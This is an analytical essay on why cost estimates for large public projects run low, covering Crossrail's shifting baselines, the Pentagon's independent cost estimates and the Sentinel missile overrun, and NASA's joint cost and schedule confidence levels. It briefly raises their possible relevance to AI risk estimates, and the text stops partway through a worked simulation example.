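# Independent cost estimates and optimism-bias uplifts in large public projects, and their possible use on AI risk estimates

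## Why estimates for large projects run low

Large public projects usually cost more and take longer than their sponsors expected when they asked for the money. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of project planning, and his colleagues found cost overruns in 86% of 258 transport projects around the world, with an average overrun of 28%. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) gives the averages by type as 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

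Several governments now have rules for correcting sponsors' estimates before approving a project. Like those sponsors, AI developers who estimate the risk from their own systems want to go ahead. Whether corrections developed for railways and missiles could also work for AI risk estimates depends partly on why the original project estimates were low.

### One railway, several overruns

Crossrail is the railway across London that opened as the Elizabeth line. The Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, sponsored it, and a TfL subsidiary, Crossrail Ltd, built it. In September 2007 its planners put construction at £8.0bn, a base estimate, meaning the sponsor's estimate before any allowance for risk or optimism. They added £4.6bn of contingency, which is money set aside for risks that may not materialise. Work on the existing network and some smaller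 items brought the total to £15.9bn, which the government agreed to fund. Estimators gave a 95% chance that the cost would stay within that sum, according to *Crossrail* (2014), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

By January 2010 more detailed planning had raised the estimate to £17.8bn. The Treasury then wanted savings, and by December the sponsors had cut it to £14.8bn. This became the baseline, the approved cost against which overruns are measured. Some of the reduction was well founded, because construction firms short of work in the recession were bidding low, and the sponsors had simplified parts of the job and allowed more time for it. But about £2.0bn of the £3.0bn reduction came from cutting the risk allowance from 51% of construction cost to 34%.

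Crossrail's outturn, or final cost, was about £18.9bn, excluding the trains and their depot. This figure is the forecast in the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021), and it barely changed afterwards. TfL's *Finance and Risk Update* (2023) still put Crossrail Ltd's share at £15.9bn after full services had begun.

A cost overrun is the final cost minus the baseline, as a percentage of the baseline. Crossrail had a baseline of £14.8 billion and a final cost of £18.9 billion, so its overrun was 28%. The percentage would be different if it were measured from another baseline.

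| Starting point for Crossrail | Amount | Overrun at an outturn of £18.9bn |
|---|---|---|
| Funding package, September 2007 | £15.9bn | 19% |
| Estimate, January 2010 | £17.8bn | 6% |
| Approved budget, December 2010 | £14.8bn | 28% |
| The same budget without its risk allowance | £11.8bn | 60% |
| Forecast after the project was replanned, spring 2019 | £17.0bn | 11% |

All five percentages are arithmetically correct. The 6% figure means that the estimate the sponsors spent 2010 cutting was much closer to the final cost than the budget they approved. The length of the delay also depends on the baseline. The full timetable began in May 2023, three years and five months after the date in the 2010 plan and five years after the date planned before that. The chairman's foreword to the London Assembly's *Euston we have a problem* (2025) calls the line four years late and £4bn over budget. Of the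 baselines in the table, only the December 2010 one fits the £4bn figure.

The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) compared earlier studies of NASA projects and found cost growth figures of 5%, −2% and 194% for the same space telescope, Chandra. The 194% figure covered the period from the project's beginning to 1992, before NASA scaled back the telescope, while the other two covered only the later design and building phases. Average growth across the studies ranged from 23% to 77%, partly because they covered different project phases and different missions.

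Most research on transport projects measures cost overruns from the formal decision to build. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that sponsors have often committed earlier, at a "real" decision to build, when the estimate was usually lower. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) shows that costs in the Netherlands grow mainly between the formal decision and the start of construction, so a baseline set at the start of construction would miss most of the overrun. An overrun percentage quoted without its baseline is close to useless, and a correction calculated from one baseline will mislead if applied to an estimate made at another stage.

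### Bias and scatter

An average correction can deal with bias, which is error in one direction, but not with scatter, which is error on both sides. *Project management of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio-transient Detector* (2026), an account of building a radio telescope, describes both. Price rises and falls in computing equipment roughly cancelled out. The budget for the dishes, which the team had little experience of planning, was too low, and senior staff had to look for more money.

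In a 2004 study summarised by Cantarelli and colleagues, Odeck found an average cost overrun of only 7.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 29.2 percentage points. If a ministry had raised every one of those estimates by 7.9%, it would have removed the average error, but nearly every individual estimate would still have been wrong. A project one standard deviation above the average would have finished 27% over its corrected estimate, and one the same distance below would have finished 27% under.

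*Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) reports that every Olympic Games in its data had a cost overrun, averaging 159% in real terms. Raising estimates by the average overrun would remove much of the error, but a host city still couldn't be sure of its final cost, because overruns vary widely from one Games to the next.

### P50, P80 and the long tail

Because costs vary, an estimate should be a range, which estimators describe with P-values. A project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 and an 80% chance of costing no more than its P80.

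An imaginary project has a base estimate of £100m and ten equally likely final costs: £90m, £95m, £100m, £105m, £110m, £115m, £125m, £140m, £170m and £250m. Five of the ten are at or below £110m, so £110m is the P50, or median. Eight are at or below £140m, so £140m is the P80. An uplift is a percentage added to an estimate to offset optimism bias, the systematic tendency of estimates to be too favourable, whatever the cause. A 10% uplift would raise this project's estimate to the P50, and a 40% uplift would raise it to the P80.

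The mean of the ten outturns is £130m, well above the median. Costs can fall only a limited amount below plan but can double, and the few very expensive outcomes raise the mean without changing the median. If the worst case were £450m instead of £250m, the mean would rise to £150m, above the P80, while the P50 and P80 would stay the same.

Cost overruns on real projects have a long tail. Of 40 NASA missions that the National Research Council examined, 19 had cost growth of less than 15%, but the average was 27%, and 11 missions accounted for 80% of the extra dollars. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which draws on 11,011 projects of 23 types, gives both the mean overrun for each type and the share of projects that overran by more than half.

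An average overrun does not by itself prove that estimators tend to underestimate costs. If the sponsor of the imaginary project had announced £110m, that estimate would have been exactly the median, but the average overrun across many such projects would still be 18%. The Dutch record looks a little like this, since overruns there are about as common as underruns but larger.

A long upper tail also means that a funder who budgets many projects at the P50 can expect to run short. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004), guidance written for the British government, recommends the P50 to such funders because savings on one project can cover losses on another. It treats the average overrun as the point that half of projects exceed, which holds if the distribution is symmetrical. With a long upper tail, the average is higher than that point. Ten projects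 like the one above, each funded at £110m, would have a total budget of £1.1bn against an expected cost of £1.3bn.

A P50 or P80 figure is also only as reliable as the cost distribution behind it. In 2014 Crossrail Ltd forecast with 95% probability that the railway would cost no more than £14.51bn, but the cost exceeded that by more than £4bn. The Department for Transport's *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024), a review of what went wrong, notes that cost reports before 2018 had concentrated on the P50. That figure proved unrealistic because nobody had yet worked out in detail how to integrate and test the railway's systems. The sponsors then asked for the P80 as well.

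### Optimism, deception and unfinished design

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of forecasting a task from its own plan while ignoring how similar tasks have turned out. Someone working through a plan can see why each step should go well, and tends to neglect the chance that at least one will not. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 35% of the time. Crossrail seems to have made this mistake after 2018. The National Audit Office found that its contractors met around 30% of their milestones through 2019 and early 2020, while the company went on planning for better productivity than that. If low estimates are honest mistakes, the remedy is information, which a sponsor who wants to know the cost has no reason to resist. Flyvbjerg recommends taking an "outside view", which means setting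 aside the plan's details and looking at what happened to a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one to predict the error in its estimate.

Flyvbjerg suspects that many sponsors already know their estimates are low. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of cost or risk to win approval, and in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) he calls it lying. Sponsors have a motive to do it when proposals compete for public money and the cheaper-looking one wins. Martin Wachs, who pioneered this line of research in American transport planning, argued that poor technique should produce errors in both directions, but the errors he found all made projects look better than they were. More data will not correct an estimate if the sponsor is lying. Either someone with no stake in approval has to produce the figure, or whoever produces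 it has to be penalized for a low one. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005), Flyvbjerg therefore calls for changed incentives as well as better methods, and his 2004 guidance suggests making local promoters pay part of any cost escalation.

Engineers tend to give a plainer explanation, which is that the design was unfinished, the scope changed, and the work was harder than anyone knew. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models reactor overruns through rework, low productivity on site and late supplies. At Crossrail, the managers who took over in late 2018 found unfinished work, faulty fire doors, and equipment that didn't match its documents. Their April 2019 plan contained around 300 activities; by August the detailed version had more than 10,000. If unfinished design is the problem, sponsors should complete more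 of it before they fix the baseline, and hold contingency until they have. They should also record separately any scope they added on purpose because it was worth the price, since that isn't an estimating error.

In his *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, Flyvbjerg argues that scope changes and similar problems are a normal part of building, and that the root cause is planners' failure, year after year, to allow for them. This seems right as advice on budgeting, since planners can allow for flooded tunnels without knowing which ones will flood. It is less useful as an explanation, because we still have to ask why planners leave these things out, which brings us back to optimism or deceit.

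Overrun figures cannot show whether low estimates come from deception or optimism, since both produce them. Wachs's argument counts against purely random error, but honest optimism also pushes estimates in one direction. Flyvbjerg proposes that deception dominates in big, politically important projects and optimism in small ones, which is plausible, but he has not measured it. Some evidence points away from deception. In a 1999 Dutch study, Nijkamp and Ubbels found underestimates of between 0 and 20% and did not think strategic behaviour had much to do with them. The official review of Crossrail describes a "can do" culture in which junior staff and contractors did not raise problems, which is closer to optimism than to fraud. Overruns can also occur without any overall bias in the estimates, if the projects that win approval are the ones whose estimates happened to be too low.

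### Re-estimate, add a percentage, or budget at a probability

Governments have mostly not waited for an answer. Their corrections fall into three families, and each copes better with some causes than with others.

An independent cost estimate is a full estimate by a body outside the project's chain of command. It is the natural defence against misrepresentation because the estimators gain nothing from approval, but they may still be working from the same immature design. An outside review is also different from an outside estimate. Government reviewers examined Crossrail in 2015 and 2017, and the company paid for external reviews of its schedule in 2017 and 2018. According to the Department for Transport, none of the reviewers foresaw how large the problems would be.

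Adding a percentage to the estimate is cheaper, and it doesn't require knowing why estimates run low. If past projects of a type overran by 40% on average, a 40% uplift offsets the average error, whether the cause was optimism, deliberate understatement or poor ground conditions. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official manual for appraising public spending, requires explicit adjustments of this kind to costs, durations and benefits. However, an uplift cannot remove the variation between projects, and a sponsor who knows the percentage in advance can lower the base estimate to offset it.

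Budgeting at a stated probability accounts directly for scatter in project costs. The approving body decides how much risk of overrun to accept and funds the project at the corresponding point, such as P50 or P80. Crossrail's last major re-estimate, in August 2020, shows that this can work. By Crossrail's own account (Crossrail, 2023), the re-estimate put the extra money needed at up to £1.1bn at P80, and reserves and risk made up about 53% of the remaining cost. The estimate held to the end. However, when Crossrail made it, the company had two years of painful experience to draw on and had completed most of the construction. A new project has neither advantage, so its cost distribution must come from another source.

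In practice the families overlap. Designers of fusion power plants have no finished plants to learn from, so they now use overrun records from nuclear fission, space missions and large scientific facilities to set uplifts for a chosen confidence level (P50, P70 or P80). *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) says that such records may not transfer well, but calls the method the only pragmatic one available at this stage.

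## The Pentagon's independent cost estimates and the Sentinel missile

US Department of Defense weapons programmes can run for decades, and the armed service that wants a weapon makes the first estimate of its cost. As a check, a separate office must make or approve an independent cost estimate before engineering development begins and again before production. Congress strengthened that office in 2009, and the department's own comparison of programmes before and after that year looks very favourable to the change. Yet the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81% within four years of the programme's approval.

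### An office with its own line to the Secretary

Congress set up the present office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) in the *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009*. The President appoints its director with the Senate's consent. The director may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary without any other official's agreement. Without that right, an official in charge of buying a weapon could withhold or soften an unwelcome estimate. CAPE manages no weapons programmes, so it has little to gain from seeing one approved.

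The act also gives the director prompt access to the services' cost estimates for major programmes and to any record the director thinks necessary, including classified files and contractors' private data. An outside estimator without these powers would depend on what the sponsor chose to share.

When Congress created CAPE in 2009, it moved in an older office whose Cost Analysis Improvement Group already made independent cost estimates for major weapons. Comparing programmes from before and after 2009 therefore means comparing a weaker independent estimator with a stronger one, which cannot show how much better either is than having none.

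The act is vague about staffing, requiring the Secretary only to provide "sufficient" people. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) reports that CAPE never reached the 210 civilian staff its planners thought the act required. Authorised posts, including military ones, rose from 157 in 2009 to 180 in 2011, then fell to 143 in 2020 before recovering. Many of the staff do not estimate costs, because CAPE also reviews the defence budget and studies strategy. In the 2021 fiscal year it completed a dozen detailed independent estimates, while the department had more than 80 major programmes under way. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2018 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that CAPE had too few people and too little data to do all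 the cost work the law requires, or to do it rigorously.

In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have abolished CAPE and repealed the requirement for independent estimates. Members had complained that CAPE was not open enough with Congress. The final defence act dropped the provision and instead required the Secretary to set up a separate team to criticise CAPE's methods, assumptions and data.

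### What the law requires

A major weapons programme needs three approvals. Milestone A lets it start maturing its technology and design, Milestone B lets it enter engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C lets it enter production. The official who grants each approval is called the milestone decision authority.

The current rule is section 3222 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Independent cost estimate required before approval*. As the Code stood in August 2025, the approving official may not let a major programme enter engineering development or production without considering an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost, which CAPE must have made or approved. The estimate must include development, purchase, military construction, operation, support and the people needed to run the system, whoever pays for them. It must also identify alternatives that could reduce cost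 and risk.

The law requires officials only to consider CAPE's estimate, so they can read it, prefer the service's lower one and approve the programme. The 2009 act entitled the director to join discussions of the gap between the two figures and to comment on faults in the service's method, but it did not make the director's figure binding. Officials may also have little time to consider the estimate. In 2016 CAPE signed off its estimate for what became Sentinel four days before the Milestone A decision. It had finished its estimate for a replacement radar aircraft one day before that programme's decision. Officials had presumably seen drafts, but a large disagreement that reached them in the final week would have been hard to act on.

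The wording "made or approved" also allows estimates from the military services themselves. In January 2017, service officials were the approving authority for 63 of the 109 major programmes, according to the *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities* (2017) from the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). For these programmes, the service's own cost agency normally made the independent estimate and CAPE reviewed it. That agency is separate from the service's buying organisation but still belongs to the service that wants the weapon. CAPE reviewed three of these cases in the 2016 fiscal year and agreed with the service each time.

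In December 2024 Congress narrowed the rule from every milestone phase to the two later phases. In a parallel change to the U.S. Code, it removed Milestone A from the list of decisions that CAPE must support with an estimate, though CAPE can make one when the director thinks it appropriate or a senior official asks. CAPE must still provide an estimate before the Secretary certifies a programme that has badly overrun and, since 2022, before the department signs any military construction contract worth more than $500 million.

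One argument for the change is that nobody has designed the weapon yet when an estimate is made at Milestone A. But the service can also change its plans most cheaply at that point. CAPE's 2016 disagreement with the Air Force over the future Sentinel, one of the largest it has reported, came at Milestone A. Under the present wording, CAPE's estimate would not have been required.

Reforms in 2025 and 2026 gave CAPE a larger role in budgeting. The Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* orders that a board be created, in coordination with CAPE's director, to align weapons requirements with funding. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* that another memo gave CAPE and the department's comptroller 180 days to make budgets more flexible.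 The defence act for fiscal 2026 then made fast delivery an explicit objective of the whole acquisition system, alongside cost-effectiveness. Independent estimates seem to have survived these reforms. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported in February that the Sentinel program would seek Milestone B again by the end of the year. A US official told Losey that this process typically involves a CAPE estimate.

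### From programme description to budget

CAPE's analysts begin with the Cost Analysis Requirements Description, which the programme office writes to CAPE's rules. It sets out what the programme will build, the quantities, the timetable and the expected performance. Every later cost estimate, including the independent one, uses this description.

The analysts then break the system into parts and look for the actual cost of similar parts on earlier programmes. Contractors on large defence contracts have to report their costs in a standard form, and CAPE keeps the reports in a shared database. Suppose three earlier rocket motors cost $2.0m, $2.4m and $2.5m each in today's money, and the new motor is a fifth heavier. An analyst who thought cost rose in line with weight would take the average, $2.3m, and add a fifth to get about $2.8m, whatever price the contractor had quoted. Analysts fit such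 relationships statistically when they have enough data, and otherwise rely on one or two close comparisons.

Next, the analysts adjust the estimate for the programme's own record. If the programme has already built test articles, they use those costs instead of the historical ones. CAPE says it also relies on extensive site visits. The analysts examine schedule and technical risk, add the cost of operating the system over its life, and total the parts.

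The result is different from a P80. The 2009 act had pushed towards P80 estimates by requiring CAPE and the services to disclose the confidence level behind each baseline estimate and justify any level below 80%. CAPE responded mainly by using conservative assumptions, in line with what contractors and the government had achieved on past programmes that went well. Those programmes are an odd comparison for an office whose job is to correct optimism, because an estimate based on them will be too low on average unless the new programme also goes well. In the defence act for fiscal 2017, Congress replaced the disclosure requirement with one for a discussion of risks.

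Meanwhile the service settles its own figure, known as its cost position, usually by weighing the programme office's estimate against an assessment by its cost agency. A senior financial official signs it. CAPE's policy requires it to receive the signed position before delivering its own estimate, so the service cannot adjust its number after seeing CAPE's. The service's buying and finance chiefs must also certify that the department's five-year spending plan fully funds the cost position, or that the next edition will. For a missile with most of its spending more than five years away, that certification covers only a small part of the total cost.

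If the two estimates differ by more than about 10%, CAPE and the service's cost agency meet to find out why and look for better data. They don't have to agree, and if the gap remains, they look for ways to control the cost as the programme goes on. CAPE's estimate is sometimes the lower one. In 2016 its estimate for a vehicle radio was 25% below the Army's, because CAPE expected the radio to benefit from the competitive prices of a similar model.

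As of that year, department policy was to budget to CAPE's estimate unless the approving official picked another. But the services also had to fund their programmes to their own cost positions. These rules conflict when the two figures are far apart, and the approving official has to choose. Programme managers work to a third, lower figure, the "should cost" target, because the department fears that a contractor who knows the budget will spend all of it.

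### Growth limits and two baselines

The usual American measure of a failed estimate is a breach of the Nunn-McCurdy limits on growth in a weapon's unit cost, which Congress enacted in the early 1980s. A breach is significant when unit cost grows by at least 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one, and the department must report it to Congress. A breach is critical at 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original. The department must then cancel the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that the programme is essential to national security and that CAPE finds the new cost estimate reasonable. A certified programme loses its last milestone approval and must obtain it again. An aircraft landing system that won Milestone B approval in 2008 lost it after a critical breach in 2014 and regained it only in June 2016.

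Congress added the test against the original baseline in the defence act for fiscal 2006. Until then, a programme that had overrun could reset its measured overrun to zero by adopting a new, higher baseline. Under the new test, 11 programmes had to report significant breaches that already existed.

### Did the estimates get better?

The Pentagon's case for CAPE rests on four comparisons, all from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

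| Measure | Before the 2009 act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between CAPE's and the service's estimate | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| Nunn-McCurdy breaches per year | 6.25 | 2.27 |
| Median growth in acquisition cost since Milestone B | 27% | 3% |
| Median growth in operating and support cost since Milestone C | 39% | 5% |

The narrowing gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' is the weakest evidence of the four, because two estimates can agree and both be wrong. CAPE says the gap narrowed because the services have adopted an approach like its own and now use the same cost data. That should improve the services' estimates, but it also makes the second estimate a less independent check, since a fault in the shared data or method will appear in both.

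The fall in breaches is partly due to how they are counted. CAPE warned in 2017 that figures from before and after the fiscal 2006 rule change are not comparable. When the rule changed, programmes reported old breaches, which produced a large spike in 2005, in the "before" period. The number of major programmes that could breach has also fallen, from 109 at the start of 2017 to a little over 80 in fiscal 2021.

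A drop in median cost growth from 27% to 3% is much more impressive, and the Biden administration quoted it when it opposed CAPE's abolition. The figure compares programmes that passed Milestone B in the ten years before the act with those that passed it in the ten years after. But the department made the comparison in January 2023, when the older programmes had been running for about 14 to 24 years and the newer ones for about 4 to 14, so costs on the newer ones had had less time to grow. A fair comparison would measure every programme at the same age.

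In the same act, Congress also tightened the rules on competition and prototypes and required assessments of whether critical technologies were mature. Any of these changes could have reduced cost growth without improving the estimates. The department was also defending its own office, in a report that a sceptical House committee had requested.

A median also does not show the size of the few very large overruns. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the 2023 weapons assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion in projected cost increases. The 3% figure excludes Sentinel, which passed Milestone B in 2020, just after the ten-year window closed. Even if Sentinel had been included, its 81% growth would have affected the median no more than that of any other programme above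 the median.

A stronger test would take programmes on which CAPE and the service disagreed and check whose estimate was closer to the actual cost. None of the four comparisons does this. They are consistent with CAPE having helped, and I would be surprised if better cost data had made no difference, but they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to CAPE's independence.

The comparison for operating costs is weaker still, because it compares ten years of programmes with only four. GAO's more recent evidence is much less encouraging. The military services must review a major system's operating costs five years after it first enters service, and periodically after that. In 2026 GAO reported that 14 of 36 such sustainment reviews, or 39%, showed critical cost growth.

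Cost growth is critical if the expected cost is at least 25% above the most recent independent cost estimate or at least 50% above the original baseline. Suppose the original baseline for running a fleet was $10bn, the latest independent estimate was $14bn, and the expected cost is now $16bn. The cost is only 14% above the independent estimate, but the growth is critical because the cost is 60% above the original baseline. Without the second threshold, growth already included in the latest estimate would not count. The first threshold comes close to a direct test of the independent estimates, and such tests are rare in the American record.

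The 14 cases still do not prove that estimators got 14 systems badly wrong. A service may decide to fly its aircraft for longer or buy more of them, and either would raise the cost of running the fleet. The data are also poor. CAPE examined 13 sustainment reviews in the 2021 fiscal year and found gaps in contract cost data and unreliable records of how much the services used their systems. But the department's figure, a median growth of 5% on young systems, is so far from the critical growth found in 39% of reviews that it looks like an early reading, which is also how the department describes it.

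### Sentinel: a new missile in old silos

Sentinel is the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile. The Air Force has 450 Minuteman silos around three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. The new missile also needs launch sites, command centres and cables. Scanlon (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, reports that the work covers more than 600 facilities across five states.

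The Air Force and CAPE disagreed about the cost from the start. In 2016, when the programme was still called the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, CAPE's Milestone A estimate was 35% above the Air Force's, mainly because the two used different sets of past missiles as a basis. The Air Force relied on its silo-based Cold War missiles, the Minuteman and the Peacekeeper. CAPE added the Navy's submarine-launched Trident II and the interceptors of the national missile defence system. CAPE also reviewed the quality of all the data and reported that there was nothing recent and that the older records were either very questionable or missing. It warned that any estimate, including its own, would be considerably uncertain.

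The independent office did much of what its creators had hoped. It used a wider set of past cases than the sponsor did, produced a much higher estimate, and said plainly that neither figure was reliable. But its extra cases all involved missiles and interceptors, and nobody had a record of what it costs to refit hundreds of silos from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Northrop Grumman was the only bidder left by Milestone B in 2020, as Boeing had dropped out the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*. The department thus lost a competing design that might have exposed weak assumptions in Northrop Grumman's. SOFX's *Air Force sets early 2030s target for Sentinel ICBM after program restructure* gives the approved baseline as $77.7bn.

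That plan assumed that the Air Force could reuse much of the infrastructure that supported Minuteman. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that later analysis showed a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. Officials have consistently said that the missile itself did not cause the overrun.

In January 2024 the Air Force reported cost growth of 37% on Sentinel, above the 25% threshold for a critical breach. After the Pentagon's review, William LaPlante, the department's chief weapons buyer, certified the programme in July and put its cost at $140.9bn, 81% above the 2020 baseline. Officials traced the growth to the command and launch segment, which Breaking Defense describes as ground infrastructure such as new silos, modern cabling and the easements needed to lay it. LaPlante let the programme continue but withdrew its Milestone B approval.

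If the 37% applies to the whole baseline, the January figure was about $106bn, so the estimate rose by about another $34bn in six months. The programme had built very little in that time, so most of the increase must have come from examining the plan more closely.

### Wrong prices or wrong plan?

Whatever total CAPE estimated in 2020, the official who approved Sentinel set a baseline far below the cost now expected. CAPE's estimate would have had to be 81% above that baseline to match the 2024 figure, and CAPE treats a gap of 10% as an outlier. If its estimate had been 35% above the baseline, as it was above the Air Force's figure in 2016, it would have come to about $105bn, still $36bn short of the 2024 figure.

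One reading is that CAPE failed. The law required it to include military construction, and its method includes site visits. It had been aware since 2016 that the data were bad, and the age of the silos was well known. It could have published a second estimate of the total cost that assumed the silos were unusable.

The other reading, which I find more convincing, is that CAPE estimated the cost of the programme it had been given. An independent estimate starts from the programme's description, and the Air Force's description called for reusing old infrastructure. Comparing two estimates can reveal disagreement about the cost of refitting a silo, but if both assume that the silo can be refitted, they may agree closely and still miss the risk that it can't be. CAPE had challenged the Air Force's choice of historical data, while the biggest error turned out to be in the plan that both estimates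 started from.

This is still a weakness of the method, even if no estimator made a mistake. The department wanted an independent check on the weapon's cost, but the one it got covered only the case in which the plan worked. If Congress had kept the requirement for an 80% confidence level, that would not necessarily have helped, just as Crossrail's 95% figure did not. If an analyst gives no weight to the chance of digging 450 new silos, the P80 estimate will leave them out too.

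A physical survey might have helped more than a second cost model. Engineers could have tested the assumption behind the baseline by opening up a sample of silos before 2020. That would have been awkward, because the silos held nuclear missiles on alert. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* reports the handover of the first Minuteman silo only in February 2026. But if nobody could inspect the silos, the estimators had good reason to estimate the cost of the alternative as well.

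### Still without a price in 2026

In spring 2025 the Air Force gave up on refitting its 450 old silos and decided to build 450 new ones. It argues that this avoids the unpredictable cost and the safety hazards of excavating old silos that all differ from one another. At the time a spokesperson said the new silos would go mainly on land the Air Force already owned. Hadley reports that by October 2026 the service was considering buying land for up to 120 of the 450, and had begun an environmental review to supplement the one it completed in 2023.

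In February 2026 officials said the new cost estimate would not be ready until the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026). They also dismissed a critical GAO report as out of date. In April General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told Congress that cost estimation would be complete in the summer, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In September Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were still not ready. Work on the missile has gone better than the construction. Engineers have stacked an inert missile upright, and Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, gives 2027 for the first flight. The Air Force aims to have some missiles in service in the early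 2030s.

White has said that the programme still treats $140.9bn as a cap. That figure dates from July 2024, before the decision to replace every silo and before any talk of buying land for 120 of them. A cap can force managers to simplify the design, but it can also tempt them to cut the risk allowance instead, as Crossrail's sponsors did in 2010. For its next estimate, CAPE will have to price a design that is still changing, for officials who have already named the figure they want to stay under. If the estimate is higher than that figure, the official who decides on Milestone B will have to consider it but won't have to adopt it.

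## NASA's joint cost and schedule confidence level

In the defence act for fiscal 2017, Congress dropped its 80% confidence rule for weapons, but NASA still has a confidence rule for spacecraft. Before building starts on a large project, its managers must calculate the probability of meeting both its cost target and its launch date. NASA normally commits to targets that have a 70% chance of both being met. Its science missions have, on average, finished fairly close to those commitments, but Orion, the capsule that flew astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, overran its development baseline by about half.

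### From a cost rule to a joint rule

In the 1960s, NASA planners gave each task an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely estimate, and used these to calculate probabilities for the whole project. NASA dropped the technique in 1967 because it did not improve estimates enough to justify the expense. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) traces the present policy to 2004, when GAO recommended that NASA build risk into its cost models. NASA responded by requiring 70% confidence in cost estimates.

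A rule about cost alone ignores the schedule. If managers assume a quick build, they also assume fewer months of salaries, so a budget that looks cautious may depend on an unrealistic launch date. Bitten and Hunt, in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science*, give this as one reason NASA moved to a joint rule for cost and schedule in 2009. They put NASA's historical budgets at about the 20% confidence level, which means four in five missions could expect to overrun.

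In 2012 NASA moved the requirement into its main directive on managing space projects. The analysis became compulsory for any space flight project expected to cost more than $250m over its life, for single-project programmes and for groups of interdependent projects. It is due after NASA reviews the preliminary design, just before it sets the baseline.

A confidence level is valid only on the day it is calculated, and a project can run for years after that. In 2018, when the James Webb Space Telescope was in technical trouble, GAO urged NASA to redo the telescope's analysis. NASA's *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) then added calculations for projects of $1bn or more: one before preliminary design, an update at the critical design review (when the design is nearly final), and another before assembly if costs had exceeded the commitment by 5%. Any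 project above $250m that received a new baseline also had to recalculate.

Revision F of the directive took effect in August 2021 and replaced the 2019 memo. According to NASA (2024), the revision's main changes include additional analyses for projects above $1bn. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects, still named revision F as the governing policy in July 2026. NASA had listed its expiry date as 3 August, and revision G was awaiting approval.

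### Two levels and the money between them

Each project has two sets of cost and schedule targets. The agency baseline commitment is what NASA promises Congress and the White House budget office, normally at 70% joint confidence. The management agreement is what the project manager has to work with, at 50% or more. NASA headquarters holds the difference between the two.

Suppose the analysis gives a 50% chance of finishing for $500m by June 2030, and a 70% chance of finishing for $560m by December 2030. The manager works to the $500m budget and the June deadline, while NASA promises Congress that the project will finish for $560m by December. Headquarters holds the other $60m and can release it if the project needs it or give it to another project if it doesn't. This also reduces the manager's temptation to spend the money just because it's available.

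In 2009 NASA had little reason for choosing 70% beyond earlier practice. Simulations of whole portfolios later provided a justification. Bitten and Hunt modelled a mixed set of 25 missions costing from $200m to $1.5bn each. When they budgeted every mission at the 20% confidence level, the portfolio cost 47% more than planned. At the 50% level it cost 22% more, and at the 70% level 11% more. In simulations with projects funded at the 50% level or below, NASA launched about as many missions in 20 years under 70% budgets as under 55% budgets.

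Senior officials can approve a confidence level below 70%. In 2011 a House committee complained that such exceptions undermined the policy and urged NASA to stop making them.

### How the simulation works

The project team starts with a schedule network, which lists the remaining tasks and shows which must finish before others can begin. The team then attaches costs to the tasks. Some costs, such as parts, stay the same however long the work takes, while others, such as salaries, rise with every month of delay.

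Next, the team adds specific risks, each with a probability, an effect on cost or time, and a task it would disrupt. The team also gives the ordinary costs and durations a range, usually a low, a most likely and a high value, because even without a mishap a task rarely takes exactly as long as planned. It must also specify which quantities tend to rise and fall together.

Software then draws a random value from each range, selects at random which risks occur, and calculates the total cost and finishing date. This is one run of a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities from thousands of such runs.

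An imaginary satellite project illustrates what happens in a run. One team builds the body while another builds the instrument, and final testing cannot start until both are ready. Parts cost $150m and staff cost $5m a month. The detector has a 20% chance of failing a test, which would add six months and $10m to the instrument work. The targets are $360m and 42 months.

| Run | Body | Instrument | Detector fails? | Testing | Finish | Cost | Targets met |
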